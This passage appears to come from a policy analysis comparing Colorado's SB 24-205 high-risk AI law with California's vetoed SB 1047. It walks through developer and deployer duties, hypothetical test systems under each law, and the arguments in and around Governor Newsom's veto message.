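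Banks and credit unions counted as fully compliant if they were subject to examination under rules or guidance on high-risk AI that were at least substantially equivalent to the Colorado law. The rules or guidance had to require these institutions to audit their systems regularly for compliance with anti-discrimination law and to mitigate any algorithmic discrimination.

Insurers had an easier route to compliance. They only had to be subject to an existing Colorado insurance law on algorithms and predictive models, with no test of equivalence. Read literally, the bill treated an insurer that met this condition as fully compliant in everything it did, including ranking its own job applicants. Byte Back wrote that the bill had no exemptions for whole entities, but Rice and colleagues listed insurers and banks as having such exemptions. The wording on insurers supports Rice and colleagues.

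Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time equivalent employees did not need a risk management program, impact assessments or a public statement on their website. They still had to use reasonable care, tell people about the system, explain adverse decisions and allow corrections and appeals. The exemption applied only if they used the system for a purpose the developer had disclosed, so a hotel with 40 employees would have lost it by ranking applicants with a bid-ranking tool. The hotel would also have lost it by training a hiring tool on its own past hires. To keep the exemption, it had to make any suitable impact assessment from the developer available to consumers.

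Rice and colleagues trace the reason for the relief to Connecticut, whose SB 2 was the model for the Colorado bill. SB 2's sponsor, James Maroney, had cited small businesses with limited resources that often buy hiring tools and similar products off the shelf. But headcount is a poor guide to how many people a company's decisions affect. A property manager with 20 employees might screen 5,000 prospective tenants a year. Rice and colleagues pointed to a California bill, AB 2930, that would have excused deployers from impact assessments only if they had fewer than 25 employees and their tools affected fewer than 1,000 people a year.

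The law did not ease its requirements for small developers. In June 2024, the law firm Orrick reported in *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) that legislators planned to shift the law's focus further toward developers and away from smaller deployers.

### How the law divided the duties

The law gave the software firm duties related to the product and the hotel company duties to the job applicants it evaluated. The table shows what each would have had to do about the résumé-ranking tool, assuming the hotel company is too big to qualify for the small-deployer relief.

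| Stage | Software firm (developer) | Hotel company (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying or adopting the tool | Give customers documentation on its uses, training data, limitations and testing for discrimination | Set up a risk management program and complete an impact assessment |
| Before the interview decision | No separate duty | Tell applicants about the tool, its purpose and the decision it will affect |
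| After a rejection | No separate duty | Give the main reasons, let the applicant correct wrong data, and offer an appeal |
| While the tool is in use | Keep a public statement about its high-risk systems accurate | Repeat the impact assessment and check for discrimination at least once a year |
| On learning of discrimination | Tell the attorney general and known customers within 90 days | Tell the attorney general within 90 days |

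Both companies had a duty of reasonable care. The developer's duty covered only risks of discrimination from the system's "intended and contracted uses". The enacted text puts that limit only on the developer, although Rice and colleagues applied it to deployers as well. The hotel, as the deployer, was responsible for any high-risk use it made of the tool.

The explanation of a rejection had to include how and how much the tool had contributed to the decision, and the type and source of the data it had processed. A hotel can't explain why an applicant scored 41 without some idea of how the tool works, so the law required developers to give deployers any further documentation they reasonably needed to understand the outputs. Developers did not have to disclose trade secrets, an exception that civil society groups criticized as a potential loophole. A deployer that withheld information on similar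 grounds had to tell the consumer and explain why.

The appeal had to allow for human review where technically feasible, unless an appeal was not in the consumer's best interest, for instance because delay could endanger the person's life. The law did not say whether the recruiter who made the first decision could also review the appeal. If even a modest share of the 290 applicants rejected for one post had appealed, reviewing their cases would have been a fair amount of work. In *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (2024), presented to the task force on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, Mark Champoux suggested replacing the appeal with a chance to report concerns to the attorney general.

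Developers had to report discrimination if their own testing showed that a system in use had probably caused it, or if a deployer sent them a credible report of it. According to Rice and colleagues, industry argued that developers were in a poor position to discover discrimination by their customers. The law partly allowed for this, since it didn't require a developer to monitor every customer's decisions.

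### When a customer uses a general-purpose model for hiring

Suppose the hotel buys no hiring tool, and its recruiter instead pastes the 300 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot, asks for the ten best candidates and relies on the answer. The chatbot is then a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so the hotel is a deployer with the usual duties. It is much less clear what duties, if any, the law places on the AI company that provides the chatbot.

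The company was probably a developer. As Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado Enacts First Risk-Based AI Regulation Law* (2024), the definition included anyone who developed an AI system, whether or not it was high-risk. But most of the duties applied only to developers of high-risk systems. Read literally, the law made the company one of those when the recruiter pressed enter, even if the company had no idea what the hotel was doing.

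The law softened this result by limiting the company's duty of care to "intended and contracted uses." The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024), which Rodriguez proposed on the senate floor, included the limit, and the enacted law kept it. If the company's terms prohibit using the chatbot for hiring decisions, it has a strong argument that it owes no duty of care over the hotel's use. If it advertises the chatbot to recruiters and its contract allows hiring, it has almost no such argument. Many companies would fall in between, offering their models for any lawful purpose without mentioning hiring. The law did not specify whether such an offer makes hiring an intended use, or whether a use had to be both intended and contracted for the duty to apply.

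The documentation duties covered more uses than the duty of care. Rodriguez's floor amendment required a developer to describe a system's "intended uses", but the enacted text required a description of its "reasonably foreseeable uses" and its known harmful or inappropriate uses. A chatbot's developer can easily foresee that people will ask it to rank résumés. The developer might therefore have had to document that use even though it had forbidden it and owed no duty of care over it. Champoux listed disclosures beyond a system's intended or contracted uses among the industry's unresolved concerns.

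A similar problem arises if a software firm builds a hiring tool on the AI company's model. The firm is clearly the tool's developer, and it needs information about the model's training data and limitations to write the documentation it owes the hotel. The law required a developer of a high-risk system to give documentation to "the deployer or other developer" of that system, so one system could evidently have several developers. But the AI company had to help the software firm only if the AI company also counted as a developer of the high-risk system, and it could argue that it had built only a component.

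The April bill had a separate section for general-purpose models, which it defined by their generality and the range of tasks they could perform competently. Developers would have had to document details such as the models' testing, design and number of parameters, and give businesses building on them enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. Some open-source models were exempt. Colorado's bill therefore originally regulated some models directly, although it used no compute threshold. Byte Back reported that lawmakers removed the section to narrow the bill and answer objections, including some raised at the senate committee hearing.

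Without that section, the hotel had the most duties and possibly the least information. An impact assessment had to cover only what was "reasonably known by or available to the deployer", so the hotel could legally have left out facts that only the AI company knew. But the hotel might then learn very little from the assessment about whether the chatbot marks down older applicants. The hotel could still run its own check, for example by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent age.

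BSA wanted to exclude most general-purpose providers from the law. It proposed defining a developer as a company that designed a system specifically to be high-risk, or that modified a system so that it became high-risk or posed more risk. The law would still have covered the software firm in the example, but not the AI company, unless it had designed its model for such decisions. BSA also proposed limiting high-risk systems to those intended for "making" a consequential decision, without the words "substantial factor". The software firm could then have argued that its tool was not high-risk, because the recruiter made the decision.

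## The same systems under both definitions

Six test systems show where the two coverage rules overlap and what both leave out. Three use the 500-billion-parameter frontier model from the earlier example. Its developer trained it with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at $2 per chip-hour, so it exceeds both of SB 1047's thresholds. The other three use much smaller models. Every company does business in both states, and the comparison uses the final 2024 texts passed by the two legislatures.

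The frontier model has to be hypothetical because no real model qualified while California's legislature was debating the bill. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) put the compute of the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold. Foley & Lardner (2024) put the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, at half the threshold and expected models to pass it within a year.

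The table shows each system's result and the clause that determines it. Colorado's section numbers all begin with 6-1-, which the table omits.

| System | California's SB 1047 | Colorado's SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frontier chatbot open to the public | Covered: above both thresholds, 22602(e) | Disclosure duty only, 1704; not high-risk, 1701(9) |
| 2. The same model, recommending loan refusals to a lender | AI company covered, 22602(e); lender not a developer, 22602(i) | Lender covered: lending is a listed area, 1701(3)(c) |
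| 3. Small statistical model that scores tenants | Not covered: below both thresholds, 22602(e) | Covered: housing is a listed area, 1701(3)(f) |
| 4. Specialized biology model | Not covered: below both thresholds, 22602(e) | Not covered: no decision about a consumer, 1701(3) |
| 5. Frontier model used only by the company that trained it | Covered: duties include internal use, 22603(b) and (c) | Not covered, unless it weighs in a listed decision, 1701(3) |
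| 6. Small model that helps run an electricity grid | Not covered: below both thresholds, 22602(e) | Not covered: grid control is not a listed area, 1701(3) |

### One frontier model in three settings

SB 1047's drafters most obviously had the public chatbot in mind, and the AI company has the full set of duties under the bill. In Colorado the chatbot is not a high-risk system as long as nobody relies on it for a decision about someone's job, loan or home. The company only has to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless a reasonable person would find that obvious. It is presumably obvious to someone who opens the company's own chatbot page, so the duty matters more when a shop's website presents the chatbot as "Sam from customer service".

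Oddly, the shop might escape that duty on a literal reading. The Colorado General Assembly placed it on "a deployer or other developer", and defined a deployer as a business that uses a high-risk system. A court could well have read "deployer" more broadly here.

Suppose an online lender uses the same model to review loan applications. The model recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 applicants, and a loan officer reads each recommendation before deciding. The recommendations are a substantial factor in lending decisions, so the lender is a deployer and has the same duties as the hotel that ranked résumés. The AI company's position under Colorado's law is as unclear as it is when a recruiter uses its chatbot.

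SB 1047 gives the lender no duties. Fine-tuning the model on 200,000 old loan files of 1,000 tokens each wouldn't change that, because it takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the amount that would make the lender a developer. In Colorado, the same fine-tuning could make the lender a developer as well as a deployer if the changes created a new and foreseeable risk of discrimination.

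Both laws therefore apply to this system. The AI company must test whether the model could help someone attack a power station, and the lender must check whether it is turning down too many older applicants, but neither task helps much with the other. If biased recommendations cost 50,000 people $10,000 each, the total would be $500 million, the amount in SB 1047's definition of critical harm, but unlawful lending discrimination would not normally be one of the causes that definition covers.

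The penalties differ in the same way. Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, a first violation that harmed someone or imminently threatened public safety could cost the developer up to 10 percent of the market price of the training compute, or about $17 million for this model. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) lists a maximum of $20,000 per violation. If a court treated each of the 300 refusals as a separate violation, the lender could owe up to $6 million.

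In the third setting, the AI company keeps the model to itself and uses it to write software. The July draft of SB 1047 restricted only commercial and public use, and Foley & Lardner thought its effect on in-house models was unclear. The final text covered internal use like this too. The company would still have had somewhat less paperwork, because it would have had to submit a yearly statement of compliance to the attorney general only while the model was in commercial or public use, or available for it. Whether writing software for sale counts as commercial use is debatable.

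Colorado's law imposes no high-risk duties on a company for a model that only writes code, and it expressly leaves companies free to research and test a system before putting it into service. If the company also uses the model to rank its own job applicants in Denver, it becomes a deployer, as any other employer would, but it doesn't have to write customer documentation if it has no customers for the system.

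### Three smaller models

A tenant-screening firm might fit a formula with 20 adjustable numbers to the records of 100,000 past tenancies. If the program goes through the records 100 times, the earlier rule of thumb gives about 1.2 × 10^9 operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. Even a far more elaborate product would fall far below SB 1047's thresholds. Foley & Lardner noted that many models, including facial recognition networks, cost less than $100,000 to train.

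In Colorado the formula is a high-risk system if a landlord uses its scores to choose tenants. The only real doubt is whether it counts as AI, and state bodies disagreed about how broad that term was. Colorado's Judicial Department assumed that the law applied to any work done by a computer instead of a human. It estimated that it would need $673,957 and the equivalent of 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, mostly for probation services. Colorado Legislative Council Staff assumed a narrower meaning and budgeted nothing extra. They later explained in the fiscal note *SB 26-189* (2026) that most of the state's systems for deciding things like benefit eligibility followed rules that people had programmed, and did not use "generative AI or similar methods".

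The tenant formula falls between those descriptions, since it isn't generative AI but nobody wrote its rules by hand. Like a lender's formula fitted to old loan records, it probably qualifies under the statute's wording. A points system that the landlord made up probably would not, even if both gave five points to anyone earning three times the rent. The two scoresheets could be identical and equally unfair to the same applicants.

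ESM3, which generates protein designs, is a real example of the biology model. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reported training the largest version with 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about 1% of SB 1047's compute threshold. At the chip speed and price used for the frontier model, the computing would cost about $1.5 million. Biological weapons were among SB 1047's critical harms, but the duties to prevent them applied only to developers of covered models.

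SB 1047's drafters evidently meant derivatives to include a biology model that a company made by fine-tuning the frontier model, so the frontier model's developer would have had to consider the biology model's risks. Two models equally good at designing proteins could therefore have had different legal status, depending on what their developers started from.

SB 1047 did have one provision about smaller models. A company that developed a covered model could not stop employees from warning the attorney general that any of its AI models, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have protected a worried biologist at a frontier AI company, but not one at a company that made only protein models. (The clause also fits badly with the definition of critical harm, which includes only harm from covered models and their derivatives.)

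Colorado's law doesn't apply to ESM3 in a laboratory because choosing which protein to make is not a decision about a consumer. A hospital that used a similar model to interpret a patient's genes and decide on treatment would come closer to what the law covers. It might claim an exemption for health-care organizations whose AI recommendations take effect only if a provider acts on them. But that exemption applied only to recommendations "not considered to be high risk", so it would probably not have helped much in a serious case.

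The grid model is also small. If a utility trains a network with 10 million parameters on 10 billion readings of demand, weather and line loads, the training takes about 6 × 10^17 operations, too few for SB 1047 to apply. Colorado's law doesn't cover the model either, because deciding how much power to send down a line is not a decision about whether a particular person gets a loan, a job or anything else on the law's list.

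If a city-owned utility's model recommended which households to disconnect for unpaid bills, the model might be a substantial factor in denying an essential government service under Colorado's law. But the resulting duties would concern discrimination among customers in decisions about their accounts. They would not require the utility to check whether its software could black out the city.

### Where the rules overlap

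SB 1047 depends on how much computing went into the model, and Colorado's high-risk rules depend on whether someone uses its output in a listed decision about a person. These two facts are almost unrelated. Only the lender's system meets both conditions. The public chatbot and the internal model meet only SB 1047's, the tenant model meets only Colorado's, and the biology and grid models meet neither.

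This is also why combining the two laws would not have produced a general AI safety law. A system falls outside both if its model is cheap to train and the people it might hurt are not applicants, patients or customers whose cases someone is deciding. Such a system might still do enormous harm, for example by helping to cause a blackout or build a biological weapon.

### What the grid example means for the veto

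After the veto, Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to focus only on AI deployed in high-risk environments. Newsom had also objected in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill ignored critical decisions and sensitive data. His position could be read as an argument for a law like Colorado's. The tenant model supports that reading, since Colorado's law covers it and SB 1047 doesn't.

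Colorado's high-risk duties don't cover the grid model because the law's list of consequential decisions leaves out grid control, even though a grid control room is clearly a high-risk environment. Sensitive data doesn't trigger those duties by itself either. A hospital could run thousands of medical records through a model to predict how many beds it will need next week without making a consequential decision about any patient.

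If the control room had used a frontier model, SB 1047 would have applied, but only to the company that trained the model. The utility would still have had no duties. Even the developer's duties might not have covered ordinary mistakes. If the model had misjudged demand and caused a $600 million blackout, there would have been no cyberattack, and the provision on autonomous conduct covered only acts that would be crimes if a human committed them. The state would probably have had to argue that the blackout was a harm of "comparable severity".

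A use-based rule can cover grids, but only if the legislature includes them in its list of covered domains. A later Colorado bill, which did not become law, would have limited consequential decisions to those affecting employment or public safety, according to its fiscal note (*HB 25B-1009*, 2025). The bill might have covered the grid model, depending on how broadly a court read "public safety", but it would probably have excluded the lender's system and the tenant model. Colorado's 2026 replacement law does not include grid control among its domains.

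### How many firms each law covered

Supporters of SB 1047 said the bill would apply to very few developers, without giving a figure. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* referred to "an extremely small set of AI developers". Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the groups behind the bill, spoke of "an extraordinarily small number of companies", according to *Wiener*, Transformer's report on an event with the senator. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi wrote that the bill applied only to "a handful of big companies".

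These descriptions are plausible. In July 2024, Fortune named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta as examples of leading model developers. Based on the figures from the Assembly committee and Foley & Lardner, no company yet had a model above the threshold. The bill would also have covered operators of large computing clusters, but none of these sources gives a count of them.

Opponents cited much larger numbers, which counted companies by industry. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which appeared on a California Chamber of Commerce website, cited 5,605 California companies in AI, data, science, engineering and software. It concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave, but did not estimate how many of those companies would spend $100 million on computing for one model. It also argued that startups couldn't tell whether salaries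 and data counted toward that threshold, a question it took from a June interview published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The bill text before the Assembly committee that month already based the threshold on the price of cloud compute.

The number would have grown. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected how much computing would be available for AI and how developers would divide it among models of different sizes. It forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with 90 percent confidence, and accelerating growth. One company may train many of these models, and the forecast does not account for SB 1047's cost threshold, which could have excluded some of them. So even the top of the range is compatible with a few dozen developers or fewer.

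Colorado has no comparable official count. Neither the 2024 fiscal note nor the 2026 one estimates how many businesses were developers or deployers. The 2024 note is also slightly unreliable about the law. It is presented as reflecting the enacted bill, but it mentions documentation rules for general-purpose models that lawmakers had removed. It also mentions enforcement by district attorneys, although the law gave that power only to the attorney general.

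The Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank critical of the law, seems to have overstated its reach, at least for 2024, when it wrote that "most employers with a connection to the state" would be subject to it. An employer had to use AI in a consequential decision to become a deployer, and many small firms hire without AI. Encina Advisors cited a global McKinsey survey in which 72 percent of organizations had adopted AI, but that figure doesn't show how many were deployers. A restaurant that uses AI only to write advertisements, for example, is not a deployer.

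The institute's cost estimates assume wide coverage, so they can't be evidence for it. For human resources, it started from average spending of $2,810 per employee, of which 8.4 percent, or about $236, goes to technology. It assumed the law would raise that technology spending by 5 to 10 percent, or $12 to $24 per employee, and arrived at $49.7 million to $99.4 million for the whole state. Dividing the total by the cost per employee gives about 4.2 million workers. The institute apparently applied the cost to every employer in Colorado, including those that never used AI in hiring.

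The two bills covered different kinds of businesses. SB 1047 would have applied to developers able to spend at least $100 million on one training run, most of which presumably already had lawyers and safety researchers. Colorado's deployers could include hospitals, colleges, insurers, lenders, landlords and any employer that bought a résumé-ranking tool. Many would have known much less about AI than the firms that sold it to them.

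## What Newsom's veto message argued and where its terms came from

Newsom (2024) raised three objections to SB 1047 in a veto message of about three pages. Addressing each one would take a different kind of law, and only one of those laws would resemble Colorado's. Commentators soon disagreed about whether Newsom was asking for use-based regulation and whether the objections were his real reasons for the veto.

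### The three objections

Newsom described the debate as a choice between selecting models by their cost and computing, as SB 1047 did, and evaluating "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He gave no example, but a biology model far below SB 1047's thresholds would fit the description. This objection implies that the bill covered too little, yet in the same sentence Newsom also warned about curtailing innovation. He did not explain how a law could cover more models while restricting innovation less.

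Newsom objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether an AI system was deployed in "high-risk environments", involved "critical decision-making" or used "sensitive data". He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system was involved. This accurately describes the bill's coverage rule, but the bill did not regulate those functions themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that it dealt only with whether a model was safe to release.

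Newsom objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, presumably a study of how fast AI's abilities have grown and where they are heading. Senator Scott Wiener had offered a rough version when he defended the 10^26 threshold by pointing to warning signs in models trained with a tenth as much compute. Newsom did not discuss that argument. In a statement from his office, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd". Newsom also wanted a law that could keep pace with the technology. He did not mention that SB 1047 provided for yearly updates to its compute thresholds, but his concern was partly justified because no agency could change the cost thresholds.

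The message also contains large concessions. Newsom wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. As Mowshowitz pointed out, this is hard to reconcile with a veto, because SB 1047 mainly required developers to write a safety protocol, publish it and follow it. Newsom also thought that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, which rejected one of the opponents' main arguments. The California Chamber of Commerce had told him in a September 6 letter that these were "global issues warranting federal solutions" (CalChamber, 2024).

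The legislature could have answered the small-model objection by covering any model able to help someone cause critical harm, whatever its size. A law that answered the deployment objection would look more like Colorado's. The evidence objection doesn't favor either law until someone has done the study.

### Where "high-risk" and "critical decision" came from

Lawmakers had used terms like those in the deployment objection for years, mostly in privacy law and in bills on automated decisions. An important source is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as decisions that a contract requires, but even then the person can ask for a human to step in. The California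 Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023), an analysis of a bill on the state's own software, quotes the article as one model for regulating automated decisions.

American drafters kept the focus on how a decision affects the person, but generally dropped the condition that the software decide alone. Under that condition, an employer could have avoided the rules by having a recruiter approve each of the software's rejections.

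The federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Congress has not passed, comes closest to Newsom's wording. The 2019 version, written five years before the veto, contained rough equivalents of all three of his terms. According to the summary in LegiScan's *US SB1108*, it would have required companies to assess "high-risk" automated decision systems, including those that helped make decisions about sensitive aspects of people's lives. A system that handled personal data could also count as high-risk.

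The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* used "critical decision" as its main term. Its definition was close to Colorado's later definition of "consequential decision", and both depended on a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. But the federal list of areas included essential utilities such as electricity and water, and the Federal Trade Commission could have added others. A 2025 Senate bill kept the term.

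The 2023 federal bill also had thresholds that Colorado's law lacked. It generally covered a company making critical decisions with automated systems only if the company had average annual receipts above $50 million, was worth more than $250 million, or used identifying data on more than a million consumers, households or devices. A dentist with one receptionist, for example, would have been exempt. Both measures regulated how systems were used, but a drafter who borrowed the federal definition of a critical decision would still have had to decide whether to exempt small companies.

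"High-risk" is also the central term of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force about two months before the veto. Like Colorado's, the act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit, but it also includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. A grid control room could therefore be a high-risk setting under the EU act but not under Colorado's. The EU act also has a compute threshold. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks.

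California had already adopted the term "high-risk" in a law that Newsom signed on October 13, 2023. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) required the state's technology department to inventory high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. A system was high-risk if it was used to "assist or replace" human discretionary decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The Senate committee thought that software for screening job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits or predicting reoffending would probably qualify. The committee also described a 2019 Canadian government directive with similar wording, which applied to technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment.

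State agencies have struggled to apply this definition. One inventory listed no high-risk systems, according to the California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026). A commentary in CalMatters (2026) complained that the department relied on agencies to report their own systems and had no way to check those reports. By then, a few agencies had admitted using high-risk systems. The case shows that a familiar phrase does not settle which systems a law covers, even when the same government writes and applies the definition.

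Colorado's terms had appeared in California first. AB 331, a 2023 bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have prohibited "algorithmic discrimination" and required businesses to notify people when an automated tool made a "consequential decision" about them or was a controlling factor in one. It stalled in committee, and Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2024 with AB 2930. "Sensitive data" also had a precedent in California's consumer privacy law, which already had a category of sensitive personal information.

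### Was Newsom proposing Colorado's approach?

Like Fortune, Mowshowitz read Newsom's message as a call for rules on high-risk uses. Mowshowitz wrote that it "sure looks like he wants use-based regulation", and considered this a disaster. Dean Ball, a policy writer who approved of the veto, also worried about use-based regulation. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the next day, he described it as a plausible next step for California and thought it would bury businesses in paperwork.

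Newsom may have taken the idea from Colorado, where Polis had signed the country's first broad law on high-risk AI systems four months before the veto. Newsom's "critical decision-making" sounds much like Colorado's "consequential decision", and SB 1047's failure to consider how customers used a model was its biggest difference from Colorado's law.

Newsom never mentioned Colorado, and his terms could have come from California. He had signed AB 302 almost six months before Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205. Ball's own example of use-based regulation came from California, where rules stemming from Newsom's 2023 executive order required would-be state contractors to document their uses of generative AI. The list of decisions Ball quoted from those rules, running from housing to criminal justice, matches AB 302's almost word for word, while Colorado's lawmakers had removed criminal justice from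 their list. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, contrasted the states, noting that Colorado had passed a comprehensive law while California mostly passed separate bills on specific problems.

The deployment objection may also have come more directly from industry opposition to SB 1047. By April 5, 2024, five days before Rodriguez introduced the Colorado bill, CalChamber was opposing SB 1047 because it regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". A May 8 letter from a coalition that included the software industry group SIIA (2024) repeated the phrase. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) made the same complaint in a letter that summer.

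In a September 6 letter to Newsom, CalChamber objected to regulating the development of AI "instead of the implementation and uses of it". It also raised a version of the small-model objection, arguing that the bill equated size with risk and so was "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because cheaper and more efficient models could cause critical harm unchecked. Newsom combined the same two arguments in his veto message three weeks later. Wiener complained that, according to the message, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", which also fairly describes CalChamber's position.

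The resemblance doesn't prove that the governor's office copied the letter, because these arguments had circulated for months and Newsom might have reached the same conclusions independently and used similar words. Still, he had reason to know the views of the state's main business lobby, and nothing in the message points to Colorado's statute. If he borrowed the deployment objection, the bill's opponents in California are the more likely source.

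It is less clear whether Newsom wanted use-based regulation. His small-model objection seems to point the other way, since he treats danger as a property of a model and faults the bill for missing some dangerous ones. Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, two reporters whom Mowshowitz quoted, reconciled the two objections by explaining that small models sometimes handle critical decisions and sensitive data, such as in electrical grids and medical records, while big models may do low-risk work such as customer service. On this reading, small models are dangerous because of where people use them, and a use-based law would answer both objections.

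That makes the message more coherent, but it isn't quite what Newsom wrote. He raised the small-model objection in a passage about catastrophic harm and compared small models with the ones SB 1047 targeted, which sounds more like a concern about what the models could do. His examples of good policy don't settle the question. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), issued on the day of the veto, listed 17 AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. One of them, SB 1120, regulates how health insurers use AI to decide whether treatment is necessary, which is a critical decision by almost any definition. Another, AB 2013, requires AI developers to post information about their training data, regardless of how customers use the product.

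In the same press release, Newsom asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to help develop guardrails for "deploying" generative AI. But their work was to focus on the capabilities and risks of frontier models, which SB 1047 had singled out. Newsom also directed the state's emergency office, which was already working with frontier AI companies to study threats to energy infrastructure, to examine water systems next. He may therefore have used "high-risk environments" to mean power plants and reservoirs more than hiring and lending. If so, a law copied from Colorado's would not have addressed much of what concerned him.

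The law firm Perkins Coie emphasized Newsom's preference for empirical risk assessments over broad cost thresholds, a reading the veto message also allows. Newsom clearly thought a future law should take deployment into account, but he did not propose replacing developers' duties with rules on deployment, and his endorsement of safety protocols suggests he wanted to keep those duties.

### The dispute over Newsom's motives

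On September 17, 2024, twelve days before the veto, Newsom spoke about SB 1047 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), he worried that the bill might discourage AI development and said of California's lead in the field, "I don't want to lose that". He thought that signing the wrong bills over a few years could seriously damage the state's competitiveness. He was also weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical". On the prediction market Polymarket, the odds of the bill becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent that day.

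In a press release on the day of the veto, Newsom's office faulted SB 1047 for not being a "flexible, comprehensive solution" to catastrophic risks. This looked like a reversal to many of the bill's supporters, because Newsom had warned that the bill would do too much and now seemed to be rejecting it for doing too little.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, asked whether a single person in California believed that Newsom's real reason for the veto was that the bill exempted cheaper models. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Piper accepted that there were reasonable arguments against the bill but did not count this among them, since the exemption kept barriers low for startups. She thought Newsom had given in to lobbyists and would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too. Michael Cohen, another supporter, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill didn't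 go far enough, or signed it and broadened it later. Wiener also said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to amend the bill.

Mowshowitz found three other explanations more plausible: concern about the effect on industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions. He also noticed that some of Newsom's allies did not seem to have understood the stated reasons for the veto. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanking Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate AI instead of big tech, but Newsom had just complained that the bill did not cover small models. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, remarked that California's Democrats were not trying very hard to show that a principle was involved.

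Ball, by contrast, took Newsom's promise of further regulation seriously. He cited the 17 bills and the passage about California acting without Congress, and warned readers not to assume that the governor had given up on regulating AI. But he also suspected that Newsom had timed the veto to coincide with a San Francisco 49ers football game, when few people would notice. Samuel Hammond, another policy writer, took the small-model objection at face value and predicted that opponents of SB 1047 would regret rejecting a narrow bill if the next one covered every model. Even Mowshowitz agreed that Newsom wanted to regulate AI somehow, but he did not believe that a broader SB 1047 would have had a better chance.

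Newsom's relations with the industry give some support to the skeptics. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to help him defeat a recall. Facebook and Google had spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, though on dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. But the article also reported that Newsom had recently signed a law against addictive social media feeds for children, which a trade group representing Meta, Google and Apple had opposed. He told the newspaper that his view of SB 1047 depended on who had called him last and how persuasive they were, which suggests he was still undecided in mid-September.

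The case for bad faith is weaker for some of the objections than for others. Newsom's objection about evidence may have been wrong, but he did not invent it on the day of the veto. He had already separated demonstrable from hypothetical risks at Dreamforce, and he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" in the veto message. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had drawn the same contrast in a letter of August 15, quoted by Roll Call, in which they accused SB 1047 of concentrating on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglecting "demonstrable AI risks like misinformation". In a separate letter to the speaker of California's assembly, published by House Science Committee Democrats, opponents said there was a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

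The deployment objection also fits Newsom's record reasonably well. He had signed AB 302 and SB 1120, and his preference for "surgical" bills is at least compatible with regulating particular uses. He was open about his worries for industry, since he mentions innovation more than once in the message and ends by warning against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology".

The small-model objection is the hardest to defend as Newsom's real reason for the veto. No report of his September remarks has him complaining that the bill left out small models, and covering them would have made the chilling effect worse. His signature on AB 2013 is slight evidence that the objection was sincere, because that law applies to small developers as well as large ones. The exceptions Mowshowitz quoted from it concern security, aviation and defense, not company size. But posting a summary of training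 data is a much lighter burden than SB 1047's duties, so the signature hardly shows that he would have accepted a broader version of the bill.

His later decisions suggest that he cared more about how strict a bill was than whether it covered enough models. In 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots, because its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban, according to the R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor*. That same year he signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, is limited to frontier models but requires much less of their developers (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

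## Whether training compute identifies dangerous models

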